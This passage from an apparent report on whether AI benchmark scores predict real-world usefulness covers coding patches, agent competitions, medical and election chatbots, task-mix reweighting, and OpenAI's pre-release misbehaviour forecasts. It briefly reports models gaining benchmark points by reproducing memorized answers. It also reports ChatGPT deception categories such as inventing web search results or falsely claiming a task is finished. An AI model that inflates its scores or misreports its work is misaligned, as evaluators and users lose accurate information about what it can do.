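A difference in standards doesn't average out this way. If maintainers always reject 32% of good patches, reviewing more patches measures that rate more precisely but doesn't reduce it. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of these rejections were probably about finishing touches. METR repeated its analysis with a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if it was rated more than 80% of the way there. The models' success rates were still about half of their benchmark scores, so strictness about finishing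 touches doesn't explain the whole gap.

Maintainers also differ in how many patches they accept. Suppose their acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of four maintainers will then typically be about 5 points away from the average of all maintainers, and having each one review more patches won't reduce that gap. The gap hardly affects the correlation across the five models if the same four people judge them all. But if a buyer's reviewers are stricter or more lenient than those four, the acceptance rates of all five models will shift down or up by a similar amount.

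The adjusted gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether that person was unusually strict or the models were unusually bad at pytest's code.

### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review, so METR doesn't argue that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and a deployed system that lets the model revise its work might have a much smaller gap. The review was also artificial, because the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. All the AI patches came from one benchmark and one way of running the models.

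The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a buyer would be unwise to subtract 24 points from the score of a current model. OpenAI found signs that the relation between score and usefulness was already changing. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, which suggests that the models had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. A line fitted to METR's five models will overestimate the usefulness of later models that gain points by reproducing memorized answers.

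OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after finding flaws in roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

In June 2026 the coding-agent company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to remove the gap. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and listed the faults that would make them reject a patch. A model gets no credit for a patch with any of those faults. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at release, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. These figures are average quality scores, not percentages of patches that were acceptable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since released version 2.0.

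This probably brings the score closer to a maintainer's decision, but tests and a language model judge each patch, using criteria the maintainers wrote in advance. Lu and colleagues don't report how often maintainers would have merged the patches that passed. Until somebody measures that for a range of models, a buyer can't know how large a gap remains.

A merge isn't a perfect criterion either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged patches by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of the 30 it measured, 18 delivered the required improvement, while nine made no significant difference or worsened performance. A buyer who needs faster software would therefore have to measure its speed, even if the benchmark predicted maintainers' decisions perfectly.

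## An agent competition with public and hidden tests

METR's comparison of benchmark scores with maintainers' decisions covered only five models. The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench competition covers up to 20 entries, although their scores can be compared only with results on a second test, not with real use. Teams built AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, to help maintain industrial equipment. Each team tried to raise its score on a public leaderboard, and the organisers later ran its best entry on hidden tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation between public and hidden scores of 0.69 in one track and −0.13 in the other.

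### Eleven public tasks and eleven hidden ones

Only 11 of the 149 registered teams completed everything needed for the final ranking. All the agents ran on the same model, Llama-3-70B. In the planning track, teams could change only the instructions and code that turn a request into a plan. In the execution track, the plan was fixed, and teams could change only how the agents carried it out.

Each test had 11 tasks, and an agent either completed a task or didn't, so one task was worth about 9 points. Teams never saw the requests in either test, only their scores and some feedback on the public one. The hidden requests closely resembled the public ones. For example, one public task was to summarize a chiller's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart covered only the first week of that month.

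| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.1% |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

In execution, the public leader completed eight public tasks but only five hidden ones, while two teams went from five to seven.

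The average planning score fell by 11.3 points from the public test to the hidden one, a drop that a rank correlation doesn't measure. Some of this drop probably came from the tasks. On the hidden test, there were four tasks that no entry completed, so the highest possible score in practice was seven out of 11, or 64%. On the public test, there were three tasks that almost no run completed, which left a practical maximum of eight out of 11, or 73%. An agent that reached both maximums would therefore have lost 9 points.

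All 35 runs scored zero on every measure, including clarity, on one of the four impossible tasks, which was to say what types of time series analysis the system supported. Agents had completed a similar public task in 79% of runs. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues infer that the agents declined to act, but a fault in the task could produce the same result. If agents could otherwise have completed the task in four out of five runs, such a fault would lower the average by about 7 points. Difficulty can't explain everything, though, because the average execution score fell by only 1.4 points.

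### Ties and short tests

The public ceiling also produced ties, so the public ranking couldn't separate some entries. Four planning teams shared the top score of 73%, and an entry that made only cosmetic changes to the organisers' starter prompt also reached it.

The final ranking was also sensitive to how the scores were combined. The organisers used public scores, hidden scores and a measure of how closely answers matched in meaning, but left that measure on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. When Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weights, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

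With so few tasks, luck also matters. We estimate from how often runs completed each public task that chance alone would typically move an entry's score by up to 11 or 12 points. If the entries' true abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, two such tests would have an expected correlation of only about 0.43, even if they measured exactly the same ability.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem when researchers shorten them. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested several ways of choosing a small set of questions to stand in for a full benchmark. With ten questions, no method correctly ranked two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at least 80% of the time. Reliably ranking models with similar scores often took as many as 250 questions.

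This makes it hard to learn from individual entries. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues suggest that worked examples in the prompt helped planning agents generalise, because one entry that used them fell by 9 points while the other three top entries fell by 18. But that difference equals one hidden task, and one of the three entries that fell by 18 points also used worked examples.

### The uncertainty of a correlation

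A correlation computed from 20 entries is itself an estimate, and another 20 entries would give a different one. Its errors don't follow a bell curve, because r can't go above 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that largely solves this:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

On the z scale, the errors roughly follow a bell curve with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. To get a 95% interval, we convert r to z, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert both ends back to r.

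For r = 0.69 and n = 20, z is 0.848 and the standard error is 0.243. The interval for z runs from 0.373 to 1.323, which corresponds to correlations from 0.36 to 0.87. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more entries and how that affects the reduction in the prediction interval.

| Entries | 95% interval around r = 0.69 | PIR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 to 0.92 | 1% to 61% |
| 20 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 7% to 50% |
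| 50 | 0.51 to 0.81 | 14% to 42% |
| 200 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 21% to 35% |

With 20 entries, the public score might barely shorten the prediction interval for a hidden score, or it might cut the interval in half. These figures are approximate because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations and is less accurate for ranks with many ties.

For the execution track, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the result is consistent with a fairly strong negative relationship, no relationship, or a moderate positive one. The number of teams is also somewhat uncertain. An appendix gives the planning correlation as 0.62, and its significance tests fit 11 teams in each track better than 20 in planning and 13 in execution. With 11 teams, the execution interval would widen to −0.68 to 0.51.

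The difference between the tracks is about 2.5 standard errors on Fisher's scale, so it is probably not all luck, although many of the same teams entered both tracks. Public execution scores may still be useful. A correlation of 0.4 would fit the data, and a test with that correlation would help someone choosing among many agents.

### Ranking agents by how well they transfer

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues use this competition to support their case for judging agents by how well their ranks carry over to new tasks. Since a correlation belongs to a whole set of agents and no single agent has one, they propose a score for each agent:

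average score − β × variation in rank across new tests − γ × spread of its scores across tasks.

The weights β and γ still have to be estimated, and the average has its own weight. Under this weighting, an agent that came third, fourth and third on three new tests could rank above one that came first, twelfth and second. Such a ranking could suit a buyer who expects the work to change, but a buyer with a fixed set of tasks has less reason to give up average performance for stability on other tasks.

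Patel and colleagues say they would consider their concern moot if rank correlations between old and new tasks were generally 0.85 or higher. The entire interval for the execution result is below that threshold, but the planning interval just includes it. They call the execution result "suggestive only".

A short test can fall below the threshold because of noise. Under the same assumptions as before, two tests of exactly the same ability would need more than 80 tasks each to reach an expected correlation of 0.85, and the competition's tests had 11. To show that rankings don't transfer, researchers would also have to run the same agents again on the same tasks and show that the rankings from those two runs agree much better than the public and hidden rankings do.

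Patel and colleagues also cite Exgentic, an evaluation of general-purpose agents, which found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 among the 15 pairs of its six benchmarks. The lowest and highest correspond to PIRs of roughly 5% and 47%. If every pair had a true correlation of 0.65 and each estimate came from 20 agents, chance alone would typically spread the 15 estimates from about 0.34 to 0.83. So the range needn't mean that some pairs of benchmarks are much more alike than others. An average correlation of about 0.65 would still leave three quarters of the prediction interval's width.

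None of this evidence comes from deployment. The competition's hidden tasks used the same model, similar requests about chillers and the same kind of automatic grading as the public ones. Real operators would ask about other equipment and word their requests differently. In one industrial benchmark that Patel and colleagues describe, agents completed 84% of tasks about bearings but 43% of those about motors. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting rankings to outcomes such as false alarms or how often operators override an agent.

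### Twenty entries are fewer than twenty independent cases

Fisher's formula treats every entry as an independent draw. AI systems are rarely independent, because developers train on much of the same text, build on one another's open models and copy methods that work. In the competition, every entry used the same model and started from the same template. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues found that 88% of the execution programs they examined used variants of one strategy, catching bad intermediate outputs and redirecting them.

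Models from different developers also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Knowing which model another was derived from can also help predict its scores. In an experiment on models derived from a common base, a method that used their family tree achieved a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual performance, compared with 0.46 for the next best method (*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, 2025).

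The cost of this resemblance is easiest to calculate for an average. If k quantities have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times the variance of one of them. For independent quantities it would be 1/k. The average is therefore only as precise as an average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent quantities. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or 2.6. With a different method, *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three independent voters.

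We can't simply replace the competition's 20 entries with two or three, because a mistake that all the agents make lowers every score and leaves the correlation between public and hidden scores alone. The correlation becomes less certain when related entries resemble each other both in their public scores and in their residuals. Suppose 20 entries form five groups of four, and that within a group the public scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the residuals one of 0.6. We can then use the product, 0.48, in place of φ, and the group size in place of k − 1 plus one:

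20 / (1 + 3 × 0.48) = 8.2 effective entries.

The interval around r = 0.69 would then run from about 0 to 0.94. These groups are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how much the competition's entries depended on one another, but the interval of 0.36 to 0.87 is probably too narrow.

### Why the top scorer falls back

The entry at the top of a leaderboard is usually both good and lucky, and it has to be lucky again to do as well on a new test. If scores consist of true ability plus independent noise, the best estimate of an entry's ability is

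average + reliability × (score − average).

With a reliability of 0.43 and an average score of 54%, an agent that scores 73% is expected to score about 62% on a new test of the same difficulty, and an agent that scores 35% is expected to score about 46%. If the new test also measures something slightly different, an agent's expected lead over the average shrinks further. In standard deviations, the expected lead is the old lead multiplied by the correlation between the two tests, so a correlation near zero would leave the top scorer with almost no expected lead.

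The four entries tied for the lead in planning scored 18.7 points above the average on the public tasks and 14.1 points above it on the hidden ones, so they kept about three quarters of their lead. The leader in execution fell below the average on the hidden tasks. Both results are compatible with the formula, but so few entries are a weak test of it.

Choosing the best of several attempts increases the role of luck in a score. The organisers used each team's highest public score, and one team completed 31 planning submissions. Teams generally made more attempts in planning than in execution, which may partly explain why planning scores fell more.

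AI developers can make the same kind of choice privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and that developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected. To see how much chance affected the scores, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

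The expected gain from luck is

standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m,

where ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors and m is the average maximum of that many independent draws from a bell curve. For 27 draws, m is about 2.0. On a 1,000-question test where the variants are all equally good and score about 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 2.5 points if their errors were independent. They aren't, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a correlation of 0.46 between the scores of related variants in one family, when only the choice of questions varied. That would reduce the gain to about 1.9 points.

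Such a gain is small next to the range of error rates a buyer faces, but it can easily change a ranking. Yang and Chen examined 394 adjacent pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in 391 of them the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically reliable, even without any hidden selection. One of the other three leads would also become unreliable if the developer had privately tested three or more variants. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes correcting published scores for selection, and in one example the correction lowers a score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%.

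These corrections adjust for luck on the same kind of test. A developer who picks the best of 27 variants may also pick one that particularly suits that leaderboard's questions or voters. That advantage would reappear if the leaderboard repeated its test, so correcting for chance would not remove it. But a buyer with different tasks might not benefit from it.

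## Medical and election advice: the model tested alone and the system people use

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide what to mention and whether to follow the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, performed alone and when members of the public used them. When the models received a full description of a medical case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

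The study first appeared in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Andrew Bean, its first author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best of five courses of action for each scenario, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

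The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered, and the researchers counted the conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

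The researchers tested each model alone by giving it the full text of a scenario and asking it the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition came up in users' conversations | Right course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

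Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. The control group was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in at most about 48% of answers.

The middle column shows that a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. More than a quarter of the models' successes when tested alone were therefore lost because of what people asked and how the models replied. At least half of the rest were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

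The researchers also read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o therefore had some reason to answer differently, although Bean and colleagues present the answers as inconsistent. The model's bigger mistake was probably failing to ask the first person how the headache began.

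Differences between the models also shrank when people used them. Tested alone, the best and worst models were 16 points apart on the course of action. The published test statistics imply that each group of chatbot users was within about two points of the control group. A hospital that chose GPT-4o because it did best alone would have gained very little.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out a case. Someone who is ill might describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are frightened.

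### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer can't run a trial with 1,298 people for every new model, so Bean and colleagues tested two cheaper predictors. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected the 236 questions that involved the scenarios' conditions and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' accuracy in the matching scenario. Exam scores and user accuracy were largely uncorrelated. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, and their exam scores exceeded their users' accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users were right less than 20% of the time.

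Noise must be part of the reason that correlation is weak. Only six of the questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. If a model can answer 80% of possible tinnitus questions, its score on six of them will typically be off by about 16 points. The comparison also covers ten scenarios but only three models, so it is mostly about which medical problems people get wrong with a chatbot. Researchers would need many more models to learn whether exam scores predict which chatbot is better. But noise doesn't explain the size of the gap, which is much larger than the one between SWE-bench scores and maintainers' decisions.

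The second predictor was a simulated patient. GPT-4o received a scenario, played a patient without medical knowledge, and consulted one of the three models before answering the two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for the human participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

Bean and colleagues call the simulations only weakly predictive of people's choices. For GPT-4o, when accuracy was ten points higher with simulated patients in one scenario than in another, it was only 3.3 points higher with people. The slope is 0.33, with a 95% margin of 0.25 either way. But a small slope can go with a strong correlation if the predictor varies much more than the outcome, and the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.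 We can recover the correlation from the slope's margin:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the slope divided by its standard error and n is the number of scenarios. The standard error is 0.25/2.31, or 0.11, so t is about 3.0 and r is about 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.63 for Llama 3 and 0.39 for Command R+.

So the simulations may have been a fairly good guide to the scenarios in which people would choose badly, although they overstated how often people would choose well. The evidence is thin because there were only ten scenarios, and the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The simulations were not a useful guide to how well people would name conditions, since the correlations were close to zero for two models and negative for Llama 3.

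### Newer medical products

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people would get better results with them. Several later studies tested newer models and products on written cases. In one, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

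*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) also reports from the same test that recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide 95% interval of 3.7 to 36.6. If real patients' families often play down symptoms, the product's error rate in use could be quite different from its rate on neutral descriptions.

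A model can give different advice even when the wording is identical. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a study in which researchers gave models each case several times. In 42% of the cases, GPT-5's recommendation was right on some runs and wrong on others. An average over many runs would still be a fair estimate of its error rate on those cases, but a single run would be weak evidence of how it handles any one of them.

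Developers can change much of this without training a new model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* compares models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with and without a short instruction about helping people decide what care to seek. The paper argues that doctors do much of the diagnostic work by asking questions. In an older study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A chatbot instructed to ask such questions is a different system from one without that instruction, although both have the same model and the same MedQA score.

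None of these tests on written cases can show how much of the gap between models and their users remains, because that requires users.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Millions of Americans had to find out how to vote before the November 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers copied common Google searches word for word, so the questions resembled real ones, but nobody asked follow-up questions or acted on the answers.

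In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

Claude came last even though Anthropic's best models were among the strongest available in 2026, an order that a buyer going by general capability would hardly have expected. We can't conclude that benchmark scores failed to predict these error rates, because Gardner names products and not model versions. A company may offer several models under one product name, and without the version nobody can look up the right scores.

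To estimate how much a score could have helped, suppose the four remaining products each had an error rate of 7%. The seven rates would then have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a capability score correlated with them at 0.73, as two benchmarks typically do with each other, the residual standard deviation would be 6.8 points. The 95% interval for a product with an average score would run from about 1% to 27%. For a product with a score one standard deviation above average, the predicted error rate would be 7% and the interval would end at 20%. An error rate of one in three would be surprising, although these intervals assume a bell curve, which fits the rates poorly because most are low and two are very high.

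The parts of a product other than its model could easily produce differences of this size. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT may have run similar models in October, when their error rates were 25% and 10%. Voting rules change often and differ between states, so an answer depends heavily on what the product looks up. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now uses registration deadlines, polling places and other requirements that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. OpenAI announced on 20 October that this was in use across the US. ChatGPT's error rate could therefore have fallen during the month of the test without any change in its model or the model's benchmark scores.

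### How strict the standard is

Other election tests in 2026 found very different failure rates, partly because they counted different things. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, counted incomplete answers as well as wrong ones in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that also judged bias and the choice of sources.

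| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| ISD | Could meaningfully mislead | 12% |
| ISD | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

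Within each test, applying a stricter standard to the same answers more than doubled the failure rate. The questions and products also varied between tests, so they must explain some of the differences between them.

CyberScoop reports an even larger contrast, from tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan by the States United Democracy Center, which works with state officials on elections. The error rates of the two models tested had dropped to zero in 2026, but when the testers asked ChatGPT who was running in the current primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter checking whether a particular date is right could rely on the zero error rate, but one who wants to see all the candidates needs the 88.9% figure. A general capability score can't predict the system's error rate until someone decides which of these figures counts as the error rate.

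### The same system with different tasks

A system's error rate also depends on what people ask it. Suppose system X makes errors in 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Its overall error rate is

5% × share of easy tasks + 40% × share of hard tasks.

The system is wrong 8.5% of the time if 10% of a buyer's tasks are hard, and 29.5% of the time if 70% are hard. The next table adds a second system, Y, which is wrong on 12% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones.

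| Share of hard tasks | Error rate of X | Error rate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 29.5% | 17.6% |

A benchmark with 10% hard tasks would rank X first, but Y is the better choice for any buyer if more than about 26% of their tasks are hard.

Differences in task mix also limit how well any single score can predict error rates. Suppose 100 buyers all use system X, and the share of hard tasks has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across them. Each extra point of hard tasks adds 0.35 points of error, so their error rates have a standard deviation of 5.25 points, although the model's score is the same for all of them. Now suppose error rates across many models and buyers have a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the invented population with an average of 20%, and task mix alone would produce a standard deviation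 of 5.25 points. Even a benchmark that captured everything else would then have a correlation of at most 0.48 with the error rate, and the PIR would be at most 12.5%.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that the gap between a benchmark and actual use isn't random noise when it comes from task mix. The average loss from errors is higher in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst. In terms of error rates,

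error rate in use − benchmark error rate = sum over task types of (share in use − share in benchmark) × error rate for that type.

For system X and the buyer with 70% hard tasks, this gives 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 5 = 21 points, the difference between 29.5% and 8.5%. A buyer can estimate the gap in advance by counting how often each kind of task comes up.

In a related paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) gives a reason why users might often meet more errors than a benchmark average suggests. He compares an AI model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. Between pylons, the model interpolates from the known points on either side, and longer spans are riskier. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the span under a randomly chosen point on the bridge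 averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

In the full model, the pylons are placed randomly along a line, averaging λ per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ because longer gaps contain more tasks. The expected squared error in a gap is a sixth of its length. Users therefore encounter an average squared error of 1/(3λ), twice the average from a test that weights every gap equally. Training on more data increases λ and reduces both averages, but the ratio stays at two.

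This explains how a model can keep improving on benchmarks and still fail surprisingly often in use. But it assumes that the benchmark gives every gap equal weight, which benchmark designers often don't do. Some deliberately collect hard problems, which would make the benchmark error rate higher than the one users see. Users can also learn what a system does badly and stop using it for that. In Gans's example, a walker who could see the pylons would cross only the short spans. So we can't assume that a benchmark always understates the error rate users see.

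In *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, Zora Wang and colleagues matched examples from benchmarks for AI agents to statistics on American jobs. They found that the benchmarks generally emphasise software development, while most people's work is more varied. An insurance company that chose an agent by its average score on such benchmarks would mostly be selecting for programming ability.

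In the election test, the products refused, failed on or did not answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. At those rates, if 30% of a voter service's questions were in Spanish and the rest in English, people would get no answer about 19% of the time.

### Reweighting a benchmark

When a developer publishes results for each type of task, a buyer can correct for task mix by giving each benchmark item the weight

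share of this type in the buyer's tasks / share of this type in the benchmark.

Suppose system X took a benchmark with 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, and got 45 easy items and 40 hard ones wrong. A buyer whose tasks are 70% hard gives each hard item a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7 and each easy item a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The weighted number of errors is 40 × 7 + 45 × 1/3 = 295 out of 1,000, so the error rate for this buyer's mix of tasks is 29.5%.

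The corrected estimate of 29.5% is much better for this buyer than the original 8.5%, but it is less precise because most of it depends on 100 hard items. Its 95% margin is about 6.7 points either way, compared with about 1.6 for the original. With these weights, the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 200 items that already matched the buyer's tasks.

Many benchmarks don't sort their items into types that match a buyer's work. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs no labels. It turns the text of each task into a list of numbers and estimates how likely a similar task is to appear in the old benchmark and in the new set. The ratio of these two likelihoods is the item's weight, and the method caps large weights so that a few unusual items can't dominate the result. For four CodeLlama models and nine coding benchmarks, the predicted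 correctness scores were off by 1.1 percentage points on average.

That is very accurate, but the new tasks were other coding benchmarks, and the models were old and from a single family. Shi and colleagues also have to assume that every type of task in the new set has some chance of appearing in the old one. If a buyer's staff ask about a new tax law and the benchmark contains no such question, the buyer has no result to give more weight to. The buyer's hard tasks may also be harder than the benchmark's, and then the benchmark's error rate for that type of task will be wrong for the buyer, even if the buyer has counted the types correctly.

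The medical study shows that reweighting questions helps little when errors come from how people use the chatbot. Bean and colleagues selected only the exam questions about the scenarios' conditions, which in effect gave every other question a weight of zero. The scores still didn't predict what people would do with the chatbots, because an exam question contains all the necessary facts and nobody has to interpret the answer. A company could instead test a new model on real past conversations, which would at least preserve the incomplete messages people write.

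Reweighting an error rate also can't show how bad the errors are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 for the same data-analysis program 20 times. Three of the programs didn't run, and eight did about as well as middling entries from human experts in an old competition. Two others ran normally, but their estimates were typically off by more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome. Each of those two adds as much to an error rate as a program that didn't run, a failure the user would notice immediately.

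## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates before release

OpenAI has tested new ChatGPT models on real past conversations before releasing them, then checked whether the results predicted the models' behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often each new model would misbehave in 20 specific ways. Across three releases, the forecasts and the measured rates have a correlation of 0.91. But for GPT-5.4, the only release where the researchers hadn't already seen the outcomes, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

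### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. They randomly sample user messages from conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply, which no user sees.

A second AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply, using separate instructions for each kind of fault. If it flags 12 of 100,000 replies for violent wrongdoing, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. An automated audit also searches the replies for faults that no category covers. The researchers then freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions. After the release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

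Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as harassment and sexual content. Most of the other nine are kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. The data are about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4).

The sample avoids the problem of task mix almost entirely, because it already contains easy and hard requests in the proportions that users send them. The forecasts do assume that people will ask the new model for much the same things. The sample also excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data, temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, and everything that other companies build on OpenAI's models through its API. The forecasts therefore don't cover use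 by a company that buys access for its employees or its own product.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. Suppose a fault occurs in 5 of 100,000 replies, and the grader also wrongly flags 10 good ones. The forecast and the measured rate could then both be 15 per 100,000, three times the true rate. Graders do make such mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, attributes the model's poor score on a test for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

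### A forecast from difficult prompts

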